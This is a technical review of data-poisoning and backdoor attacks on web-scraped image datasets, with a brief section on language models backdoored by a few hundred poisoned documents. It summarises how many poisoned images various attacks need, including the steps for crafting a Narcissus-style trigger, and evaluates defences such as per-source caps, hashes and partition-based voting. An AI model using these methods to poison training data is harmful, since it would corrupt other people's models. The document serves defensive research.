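| 300 | 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

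Neither the share of poisoned images nor their count determines success on its own. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. If only the share mattered, both columns would be flat, and the fall shows that the count isn't the only factor either, since a higher count would not then reduce success. The standard errors are about 7 percentage points or less, so these changes are far too large to be chance.

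Schwarzschild and colleagues don't explain why the attacks behave so differently, but part of the reason may be that the clean-label backdoor was the only one they tested on networks trained from scratch. A network trained from scratch on only 500 pictures learns very little about the images or the trigger. The other three attacks started from a network that already recognised the ten classes.

### Comparing equal counts at different shares

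Two more experiments in the same paper used the same set-up, so we can compare equal numbers of poisoned pictures at different shares. The victim takes a network trained on CIFAR-100, freezes all but the last layer, and trains that layer on CIFAR-10 pictures. The attacker has a copy of the frozen network, which makes this a white-box attack.

In one experiment, the dataset grew with the number of poisons, as before. In the other, it stayed at 2,500 images (250 per class) while the number of poisons rose from 25 to 250. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each of the two triggerless attacks succeeded.

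| Poisons | Feature collision, dataset grows | Feature collision, 2,500 images | Convex polytope, dataset grows | Convex polytope, 2,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 22% | 33% | 33% |
| 50 | 10% | 23% | 19% | 24% |
| 100 | 23% | 59% | 19% | 38% |
| 250 | 14% | 93% | 2% | 49% |

(One table in the paper's appendix gives 16% and 24% for the 25-poison tests, instead of 22% and 33%.)

With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded in 14% of trials when they made up 10% of a class and in 93% when they made up the whole class. Since the count was the same, the larger share must account for the difference. Adding poisons without raising the share did not steadily improve the success rate. For these two attacks, the share predicted success better than the count did.

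The experiments can't show whether the poisoned share of the class or of the whole dataset matters, because CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes and the class share is always ten times the dataset share. To separate the two, an experiment would have to add or remove other classes while leaving the poisoned class unchanged.

Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the gains from a bigger budget as almost always small, which is true of the two backdoor attacks but not of feature collision. The backdoor attacks' success rates never exceeded 10% in this white-box test. Feature collision's success rate barely changed when the poisoned share of the class rose from 10% to 20%, then jumped to 59% when the share reached 40%. No single source in the Google Images count came near 40%, and the five largest dog sources together had only 36%.

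### When the same budget gives 92% or 1%

Details of the victim's training can matter more than any measure of the poisoning budget. With 500 poisons in the full CIFAR-10 training set, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in 92% of trials in its own set-up, but in 1% in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark with the same numbers of poisons and images.

The benchmark differed from the original set-up in several ways. It let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, while the original allowed 16. Lowering only that limit in the original set-up reduced the attack's success rate from 86% (measured in a separate run of the same test) to 10%. Rescaling the pixel values and adding data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly cropping and flipping training pictures, reduced it to 1%.

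An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the victim's network. Feature collision's 93% success with a whole class fell to 17% when the victim used a different network from the one the attacker had prepared for. Preparing the poisons against several networks raised that to 69%. An attacker who puts pictures on the web usually can't know who will train on them, so the lower figures are more realistic unless the attacker prepares for several networks.

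A budget that works in one paper may therefore fail in another, even with the same number and share of poisons. This is a reason to be careful with all the figures below, most of which come from the attacks' inventors.

### Half an ImageNet class

Most of the attacks above do badly when the victim trains a network from scratch on CIFAR-10. In the benchmark, the older ones succeeded in under 3% of trials with 500 poisons. An attack that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2020 succeeded in 26%. It is also the one with results on full-size ImageNet.

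The attack uses a method called gradient matching. During training, an algorithm repeatedly uses a batch of images to work out how to adjust the network's internal settings. A copy of the target image with the wrong label would shift those settings the way the attacker wants, but a human checker would catch it. The attacker instead makes faint changes to correctly labelled images until, together, they shift the settings in nearly the same direction.

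The paper's lowest budget on ImageNet was 641 images, about half of an average class. At that budget, the attack succeeded on eight of ten target images (80%), with one training run each. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

These results don't establish that the attack needs half a class, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that poisoning more than 10% of a class may not help. With a pixel limit of 16, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with 10% of a class poisoned, 95% with 40% and 90% with 60%. One large source might hold 10% of a class, but that share is 500 images in CIFAR-10 and only about 128 in ImageNet.

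An attacker with several target images needs to poison a larger share of the class. With the budget still at 10% of a CIFAR-10 class, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one image to 65% for two and 36% for four.

Geiping and colleagues also considered a victim who scrapes only some of the poisoned images, such as 300 of the 1,000 an attacker posts on social media. To test this, they removed a random 50% or 70% of the ImageNet training data before the victim trained on it. The attack worked in all five runs with 50% removed and in three of five with 70% removed.

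This shows that the attack can survive a large drop in the number of poisons, but it isn't a good test of scraping. The random removal took the same fraction of the clean and poisoned pictures, so the poisoned share of the class hardly changed. A real victim who missed 700 of the 1,000 poisons would probably fill the class with other people's pictures, which would also lower the attacker's share.

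### Twenty-five or fifty images

Backdoor attacks have succeeded with much less. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, argued that earlier clean-label backdoors needed many poisons because their triggers were arbitrary. A white square has nothing to do with birds, so a network looking at bird pictures has little reason to learn it. They designed a trigger that the network would already associate with the class:

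1. The attacker trains a stand-in network on public pictures of other things, then briefly trains it on examples of the class to be poisoned.
2. The attacker computes one faint pattern that makes the stand-in network more confident, for every example, that the picture belongs to that class.
3. The attacker adds the pattern to a few correctly labelled pictures of the class, and these enter the victim's training set.
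4. Later, the attacker adds a stronger version of the pattern, magnified three times, to any picture that the victim's network should misclassify.

The attacker needs no pictures from the victim's other classes, which suits someone who runs a single website. The last column below shows the percentage of triggered test images that the network assigned to the poisoned class.

| Dataset | Poisons | Class share | Dataset share | Success |
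|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, 83 people | 3 | about 2% | 0.024% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 97.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 50 | 10% | 0.05% | 85.8% |

The PubFig class share is based on an assumed class size of about 150 pictures, the average. When Zeng and colleagues tried earlier clean-label attacks with the same number of poisons, none succeeded on more than 6% of triggered images in any of the datasets.

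None of the three measures explains these results. The attack did best with the fewest poisons and the smallest dataset share, and worst with the largest class share. Differences between the datasets probably explain more. Zeng and colleagues suggest that PubFig was easy because its pictures are all faces, which makes a distinctive pattern easier to find, and because the pictures are large, which gives the attacker more pixels to work with.

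If a large source supplied 5% of a CIFAR-10 class, whoever controlled it would have 250 images, ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 25. The requirement of three photographs of one celebrity is even smaller. An attacker with $1,000 could once have bought expired domains holding about 190 of the pictures on the full PubFig list, though not necessarily three of the targeted celebrity.

Avoiding detection may take more poisons. The pattern contains fine, rapidly varying detail, and a detector that looks for such detail caught every poisoned image. Zeng and colleagues then designed a smoother pattern, and the detector caught 59% of the images carrying it. They tested this pattern with 400 poisons, 8% of a CIFAR-10 class, and it succeeded on 90% of triggered images. They don't report how it does with 25 poisons, so an attacker using it might need anywhere from no extra poisons to sixteen times as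 many.

### Whether one source holds the useful pictures

Zeng and colleagues chose their poisons at random from the class. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, show that the choice matters a great deal. They repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, always with 25 poisons, and changed only which pictures received the pattern:

- With pictures typical of the class, it succeeded on 13% of triggered images.
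- With random pictures, it succeeded on 56%.
- With unusual pictures, it succeeded on 90%.

This is probably because a network can recognise a typical bird from its beak and feathers and ignore the pattern, but when a picture barely looks like the other birds, the pattern is the easiest clue to the label. To find such pictures, Nguyen and colleagues ran the whole class through a publicly available network and measured how far each picture's internal representation was from those of its 50 nearest neighbours. They poisoned the pictures that were farthest from their neighbours.

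The 56% is also a reason to be cautious about the original result. It comes from the unmodified attack with the same number of poisons, but it is 41 percentage points below the figure Zeng and colleagues reported.

Unusual pictures also helped simpler attacks, though not always by much. With a plain patch as the trigger and 5% of a CIFAR-10 class poisoned, the attack's success rate on one type of network rose from 31% with random pictures to 86% with unusual ones. On a dataset of traffic signs, it rose only from 6% to 10%.

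All of this assumes the attacker supplies the entire class and can pick from every picture in it. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a plant species dataset in which one person in each region collects the pictures of a local plant. An attacker who controls a website that supplies only part of a class has fewer pictures to pick from.

Suppose a source has 10% of a CIFAR-10 class, or 500 pictures, and they are as varied as the rest. It would hold two or three of the 25 most unusual pictures in the class. It could still poison its own 25 most unusual pictures, which would fall roughly within the most unusual 5% of the class. The patch experiment suggests that pictures from this group make good poisons, although it used 250 of them. A source with only 25 pictures would have to poison them all, and could expect a result similar to that for random pictures.

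Real sources are rarely as varied as the whole class. A stock photo library probably has many clear, centred pictures of dogs, the typical kind that gave 13%. A photographer who specialises in dogs seen from above might have almost only unusual ones. An attacker who uploads new pictures can make them unusual on purpose, but human checkers are more likely to reject pictures that look odder.

So a source's share of a class is only a rough measure of its power. Two sources with the same number of pictures could have very different chances of success, and a count of sources doesn't distinguish them.

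### Attackers who reach only some of the victim's data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, considered a victim who combines private pictures with others from several online sources, some of which an attacker has poisoned. They tested several existing triggers under each of three restrictions on the attacker. Success fell when the attacker could supply fewer poisons. With the number of poisons unchanged, it also fell when the attacker could draw them from fewer classes or when more of them came from pictures unlike the victim's other data.

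Li and colleagues suggest that the network learns the trigger together with the ordinary content of the poisoned pictures. A trigger that has appeared only on studio photographs of dogs may therefore work less well on a snapshot of a truck. They used CLIP to design triggers that stand out more and noise that hides the poisoned pictures' ordinary content. In some settings, this more than doubled the attack's success rate.

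This can be reconciled with the finding that unusual pictures make better poisons, because a picture can be unusual for its class and still resemble pictures elsewhere in the victim's data. But it is unclear how pictures that differ from the rest of the class would affect an attack from one website. They might help by making the trigger the easiest clue, or hurt by tying the trigger to that website's style.

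Many of Li and colleagues' tests also let the attacker change the poisons' labels, so they are weak evidence about a class that people have checked. But they are still a reason to expect a single source to do worse than an experimenter who spreads the same number of poisons over the whole dataset.

### A fixed number of poisons

The clearest evidence for measuring poison by count rather than share comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They added documents meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the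 smallest, so the share of poisoned text fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016% without weakening the attack.

Applying the figure of 250 documents to image classes would be a mistake, because the attacker could write anything in those documents, whereas a clean-label poison has to look like an ordinary picture of its class. The language models also grew along with the data, and Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. In the experiments where feature collision's success depended on the poisoned share, the network stayed the same size and only its last layer was trained.

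The closest recent evidence for images comes from *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tests an attack on CLIP that pairs one target picture with many captions describing something else. With 35 such captions per target in a training set of a million pairs, the attack succeeded on 23 of 24 targets, and adding more captions did not improve the result. An older method with the same number of captions succeeded on 15 of the 24, so the quality of the poisons mattered here as well.

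Each target's 35 captions are only 0.0035% of the dataset, but they may be a large share of a class. Yao and colleagues found that in a collection of a million captioned images, over half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 captions. If the training set was similar, 35 poisons would be more than half of the captions for most classes. The attack could equally have succeeded because the poisons outnumbered the clean captions for the same class, rather than because a tiny share of poisons is enough.

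Yao and colleagues kept the dataset at a million pairs, so their results don't show whether 35 poisons would still be enough among a billion pairs. The 2023 experiment on LAION-400M used 1,000 poisons per label among 408 million pairs and succeeded in six cases out of ten. It used more poisons, but they made up a smaller share of the dataset, and it succeeded less often. The two attacks are too different to conclude much from this comparison.

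A proper test on image classifiers would fix the number of poisons in one class and separately vary the number of clean images in that class and the number of other classes. None of these experiments did that, so it remains unclear whether the number of poisons needed for a clean-label attack on a large image classifier stays nearly constant, as it does for attacks on language models.

### What 65 to 180 images could do to an ImageNet class

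For an average ImageNet class, 5% to 14% is about 65 to 180 images. If a single source supplied that many, they all passed the human check, and one person controlled them, the chance of a successful attack would depend on the type of attack and how the victim trains the model.

A triggerless attack on a network trained from scratch has not been shown to succeed with this budget. Gradient matching worked in eight of ten cases with 641 images, between 3.6 and 10 times as many as the source has. A 2026 attack by Yang and colleagues on a 100-class subset of ImageNet used 520. The levelling-off on CIFAR-10 suggests that gradient matching could work with fewer than 641 images, but it isn't evidence that 180 would be enough.

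**A backdoor attack on a network trained from scratch.** This is the more worrying case. Zeng and colleagues didn't test full-size ImageNet, but their TinyImageNet attack worked on 86% of triggered images with 50 poisons. How that converts to ImageNet depends on which measure matters:

| If success depends on | Budget in TinyImageNet | Same budget in ImageNet | Share of an average ImageNet class |
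|---|---|---|---|
| Poison count | 50 images | 50 images | 4% |
| Class share | 10% of the class | 128 images | 10% |
| Dataset share | 0.05% of the dataset | 641 images | 50% |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images, the largest source for each label in the Google Images count had a big enough share. If it depends on the poisoned share of the class, only the largest dog source did. If it depends on the poisoned share of the whole dataset, even the five largest dog sources together would fall short.

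The evidence isn't enough to tell which row is right, and differences between datasets may matter more than the choice of row. Still, this kind of attack has worked with 3, 25 and 50 images, so it would be unwise to treat a source with 100 images as harmless.

The attacker must also be able to add the trigger to pictures given to the finished classifier, and the victim must not run a detector that recognises the pattern. The pattern must survive whatever the builder does to the files. Yao and colleagues note that compression and cropping often disrupt triggers made of small pixel changes, though the attack survived random cropping in the tests by Zeng and colleagues.

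Many developers take a public network and retrain only its last layer on their own pictures. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, bullseye polytope, a refinement of convex polytope, succeeded in 85% of trials against such networks with 25 poisons, which were 10% of a CIFAR-10 class. The attacker in those trials had a copy of the victim's frozen network. When the victim used a different one, success fell to 8.5%. A source that supplies a tenth of a small class could therefore seriously threaten a developer whose choice of public network is easy to guess.

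## Reducing the share that one party can hold

The most direct way to reduce a large source's share is to cap the number of images the builder takes from any one source. In the Google Images count by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the five largest sources for "dog" supplied 14, 9, 6, 4 and 3 of the 100 results. With a cap of 3, the builder takes 15 images from those five sources instead of 36, and keeps the other 64 because no smaller source supplied more than 3. The largest share drops from 14% to 3.8% (3 of the remaining 79 images), and the effective number of sources rises from 19–25 to 27–57.

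The cap removes 21 dog pictures, which the builder can replace by going further down the results. It would remove only 5 frog pictures, because the sources for that class were already small.

A cap of 3 images per source is too strict for a large class, since 5,000 images would have to come from at least 1,667 sources. A cap of 3.8% of the class is more practical, but it would allow each source 190 images, and the backdoor attack by Zeng and colleagues worked with 25 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class of that size. To keep every source below 25 images, the dataset builder would need at least 209 sources. That is probably feasible for dogs, but it may not be for a species that few people photograph.

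### Caps by account, domain and owner

The effect of a cap depends on what the builder counts as one source. In the earlier example, 100 dog pictures come from a photo-sharing platform, six shops owned by one pet food company, and 34 unconnected websites. The table shows each party's share under a cap of 3 images per source.

| Cap of 3 images per | Images left | Busiest platform user | Whole platform | Pet food company |
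|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 8% | 30% | 36% |
| Account | 77 | 3.9% | 32% | 23% |
| Domain | 55 | up to 5.5% | 5.5% | 33% |
| Owner | 40 | up to 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

Limiting each domain to three pictures removes 27 of the platform's 30, most of them from unrelated people who posted one each. The limit hardly affects the company, which keeps three pictures per shop.

If the company had spread its 36 pictures over 36 domains, a cap by domain would remove none of them. The cap would still remove the platform's pictures, so the company's share would rise from 36% to 49% (36 of 73). A cap by domain can therefore help an attacker who has many small sites.

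A cap per owner limits the company's share, but it leaves the fewest images and requires the builder to know who owns each domain. A reasonable compromise is to cap images per account on platforms and per domain elsewhere, then look for small sources that behave alike, as researchers did with counterfeit shops and promotional accounts.

### More queries, engines and dates

Combining results from several queries or search engines lowers the largest share held by one party if a different source leads in each, but it does little to reduce the share of a stock photo library that ranks well in all of them.

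Spreading the searches over time reduces the share that a short campaign can hold. The counterfeit campaign that held 18.6% of the headphone results on one day was mostly active during a 24-day period. A builder who searched once a month for a year would have searched during that period at most once. If the campaign had no results in the other eleven searches, its share of the pooled results would have been about 1.6%.

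More searches also produce more wrong pictures for people to check. They make it harder for an attacker to gain a large share of the class, but they give a patient attacker more chances to insert a few poisoned images.

### Duplicates and agreement between websites

Removing duplicates stops an attacker from filling a class with copies of one poison, as in the simulated attacks on LAION-400M. It doesn't help against 50 different frog pictures, and an attacker can get around a check for exact duplicates by changing each copy slightly.

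Removing duplicate images can increase a source's share. Copies of five images filled 29 of the 60 places in the search results for "climate change". Keeping one copy of each would leave 36 images, so a source with three pictures that no other source had would go from 5% to 8.3% of the results. Dataset builders should therefore remove duplicates before they cap each source's share.

Duplicate images are worth recording before they are removed, because they show which pictures appear on several sites. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to poison many sites. The researchers don't test the idea and leave the details to future work.

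The rule would remove many original photographs, because an original may appear on only one site. It would keep stock photos, product pictures and viral images, and it would probably have kept the AI-made "baby peacock" pictures too.

The websites must also be independent. If the rule requires an image to appear on three domains, someone who owns three can post every poisoned image on all of them, and the rule doesn't limit how many poisoned images they add.

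Matching the copies is another weak point, because websites resize and recompress pictures and the builder has to accept near matches. An attacker could poison a popular photograph and post it on a single site, and the genuine copies elsewhere would count as matches in its favour. If the builder keeps the largest copy, as Ging and colleagues did, the attacker only has to enlarge the poisoned one. Picking a copy at random would reduce this risk.

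### Hashes for published lists

Cryptographic hashes can reveal whether a picture on a published list has changed since the maintainers made the list. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short code, and its design makes it infeasible to produce a different file with the same code. The check has three steps:

1. The maintainers calculate the code for each picture when they make the list, and publish it beside the address.
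2. A user later downloads the picture and calculates its code again.
3. If the codes differ, the user's program discards the picture.

If the maintainers are honest and the list is intact, this stops split-view poisoning completely, however many of the listed domains an attacker buys.

When Carlini and colleagues began their work, only PubFig and FaceScrub included such codes, and few people seem to have used them. For each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked the codes, and the PubFig script did so only if users ran a separate program. After the researchers contacted them, maintainers added SHA-256 codes to six lists: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional check to the download tool img2dataset. Three lists released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still had no codes.

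The check discards many usable pictures because it also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M (Conceptual Captions), 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website had resized or re-encoded them. A user who applied the check would lose 62% of the pictures still available.

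This loss could also make a class more concentrated. Suppose a site supplies 5% of the available pictures in a class and never changes its files. If only 38% of the class passes the check, the site's share rises to about 13%, so the builder should count the sources again after the check.

A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes slightly, would reject fewer harmless changes. COYO-700M includes one for each picture. But attackers can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a meaningful defence. They say the simplest solution is to store copies of the pictures, but that this is unrealistic for the same reasons the lists leave the pictures out.

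No kind of hash helps with a fresh search, because there is no earlier file to compare against. A hash also does not help if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainers made the list, because the published hash then matches the poisoned picture.

For pages that anyone can edit, a delay is more useful. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could hold each snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Editors would be much less likely to notice a faint change to a photograph's pixels.

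### Training many networks and letting them vote

Some training methods limit the damage from poisons that get into the dataset anyway. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe one with a mathematical guarantee:

1. The developer divides the training images into k groups, called partitions. A fixed rule assigns each image to one partition using only the image itself. Levine and Feizi add up its pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
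2. The developer trains a separate network on each partition. The order of the images and all random choices are fixed, so the same partition always produces the same network.
3. To classify a new picture, every network votes, and the label with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one training image changes one partition, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The prediction therefore can't change unless the attacker makes more changes than this:

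safe number of changes = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

If the runner-up would win a tie, one is first subtracted from the lead. Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes the original and adds a new version, which may land in a different partition.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a photograph, with 35 votes for "frog", 10 for "airplane" and 5 for other labels. An attacker could add or remove any 12 training images, or alter any 6, and the answer would still be "frog", however the poisons were made. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection covers backdoor attacks as well as triggerless ones, as long as the trigger doesn't fool networks trained on clean data.

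The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The last column is the number of images that could be added or removed with at least half of the test pictures still getting the right label.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy without an attack | Safe number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
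| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers nine changes, meaning nine added images or four altered ones. Even a source with 5% of a class would have 250 images. In practice, predictions may stay the same under much larger attacks, but this isn't guaranteed.

Partitioning lowers accuracy because each network is trained on so little data. With 50 partitions, a CIFAR-10 network has about 100 pictures per class, and an ImageNet network would have about 26. Adding partitions raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of partitions, but makes each network less accurate. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions reduced both the accuracy and the typical guarantee.

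According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), methods of this kind can require a developer to train and store thousands of networks and run them all for every prediction. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents an extension, Finite Aggregation, that strengthens the guarantee by using each image to train several networks.

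### Keeping each source in one partition

Assigning images to partitions one at a time scatters a single source's poisons over many networks. If an attacker adds p poisons and each is equally likely to land in any of k partitions, the expected number of corrupted partitions is:

k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^p)

If the developer instead assigns whole sources to partitions, for example by applying the fixed rule to the domain name, all of a source's poisoned images end up in the same partition. The table compares the two methods for 50 partitions.

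| Poisons from one source | Corrupted partitions, images assigned singly | Corrupted partitions, whole sources assigned |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 1 |
| 50 | 32 | 1 |
| 250 | nearly all 50 | 1 |

In the frog example, the 25-vote lead is safe if no more than 12 partitions are corrupted. If images are assigned to partitions individually, 25 poisoned images would usually corrupt more than 12. If all of a website's images are assigned to the same partition, the prediction would stay the same even with 12 malicious websites, no matter how many images each supplied. Altering an image would also no longer count twice, because the image would stay in its website's partition.

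No one appears to have tested this on an image class scraped from the web. The closest test comes from federated learning, in which many phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assign each participant to a group by user ID, train one model per group and let the models vote. They point out that earlier guarantees hold only up to a certain number of poisoned examples, but a single malicious participant can poison any number of its own.

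One experiment divided the MNIST training images evenly among 1,000 simulated participants in 500 groups. Even if 100 participants were malicious, the method was guaranteed to classify at least 81% of the test digits correctly. Those 100 would hold about 6,000 images, far more than the 509 changes in Levine and Feizi's best MNIST result. This is good evidence that the idea works when the sources are alike. However, handwritten digits are easy to learn from a few examples, and websites differ much more than these simulated participants did.

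A website's pictures may share a style, so a network trained on only a few websites could be less accurate than one trained on the same number of pictures from many websites. A large platform would fill one partition and leave too few pictures for the others, unless the developer split the platform by account. An attacker with hundreds of domains would still have pictures in most of the partitions.

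### Weighing sources by how far to trust them

A developer with a small set of trusted pictures can use it to judge the other sources. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, calculate each source's discrepancy from the trusted set. This is the largest difference between a classifier's average error on the source and its average error on the trusted pictures, over all the classifiers that the training could produce. They then choose weights for the sources, adding up to one, that make this total as small as possible:

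sum of (weight × discrepancy) + λ × √(sum of (weight² ÷ number of images))

The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted set, while the second favours using many sources. If every source supplies the same number of images, the second part shrinks as the effective number of sources (calculated from the weights) grows. The developer sets λ to balance the two parts. In the experiments by Konstantinov and Lampert, weighting sources this way worked better than training on everything or on the trusted set alone.

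The method should be good at finding a website full of mislabelled or useless pictures. It is less promising against a few clean-label poisons, because a source with 25 faintly altered pictures among 250 may look almost normal by this measure.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in theory, a training method can be sure of approaching the lowest possible error without a trusted set, provided it has enough data from separate sources and fewer than half of them are corrupt. The method keeps each source that closely resembles at least half of the others, then trains on everything it has kept. No method can guarantee this if an attacker can corrupt a fixed fraction of a single dataset, even with unlimited data. Merging the sources first therefore loses the guarantee, which is a strong reason to record where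 every picture came from.

A strict cap, such as three images per website, limits what each site can do but also makes the bad ones harder to identify, because a few images give little evidence about whether a site is honest. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, with a fixed fraction of corrupt sources, adding more sources isn't enough to bring the error as low as possible. Each source must also supply more images. A builder could avoid this problem by examining all of a website's images before applying the cap.

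These results apply to web images only to a limited extent. The honest sources must all provide the same mix of data, but a pet shop and a wildlife photographer provide different mixes. The results also concern average error on ordinary pictures, and a backdoor or an attack on one chosen photograph can succeed without noticeably raising that average.

### How much poison any defence can tolerate

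Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if the most data-efficient training method needs n clean examples to classify a certain picture correctly, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisons among N training examples, within a constant factor. If n is 1,000 and N is 50,000, the limit is roughly 50.

The reasoning is that if one in every n examples is a poison, a random sample of n examples, just enough to learn from, will usually contain at least one. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simplified problems. In the easiest, the pictures are already sorted perfectly into K groups and the method only has to learn each group's name. Here n is proportional to K, so the limit is proportional to N/K, the average class size.

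If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and improving it means training networks that need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this with stronger data augmentation, which varies the training pictures more. At similar accuracy, the number of changes the method could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs. Doubling the CIFAR-10 figure of nine would give eighteen changes, which is still only nine altered images because each one counts as two changes.

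The conjecture assumes a stronger attacker than someone who posts pictures online. This attacker knows what clean data look like in general, can add and remove examples, and doesn't have to use correct labels. The conjecture also applies to one test picture at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it therefore overestimates attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, since one set of poisons may not work on many pictures at once.

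Another group of defences trains a single model but limits how much any one example can change it. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves that two leading defences of this kind can fail completely for simple linear models with enough parameters. The threshold is 169 times the square of the ratio of honest examples to poisons. With 100 honest examples per poison, it is about 1.7 million parameters. With 10,000 per poison, roughly the ratio if an attacker holds a tenth of one ImageNet class, it is about 17 billion. The proof uses idealised data and lets the attacker choose both the examples and their labels, so these numbers don't transfer directly to image classifiers trained on checked images.

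The Lethal Dose Conjecture is stated in terms of individual examples, but a similar constraint applies when a developer assigns whole sources to partitions. The first 100 results for "dog" came from between 27 and 69 sources. If each network needed pictures from five sources to recognise dogs reliably, there would be enough sources for 5 to 13 networks. Even if all the networks agreed on a label, the guarantee would cover at most two corrupt sources with 5 networks, or six with 13.
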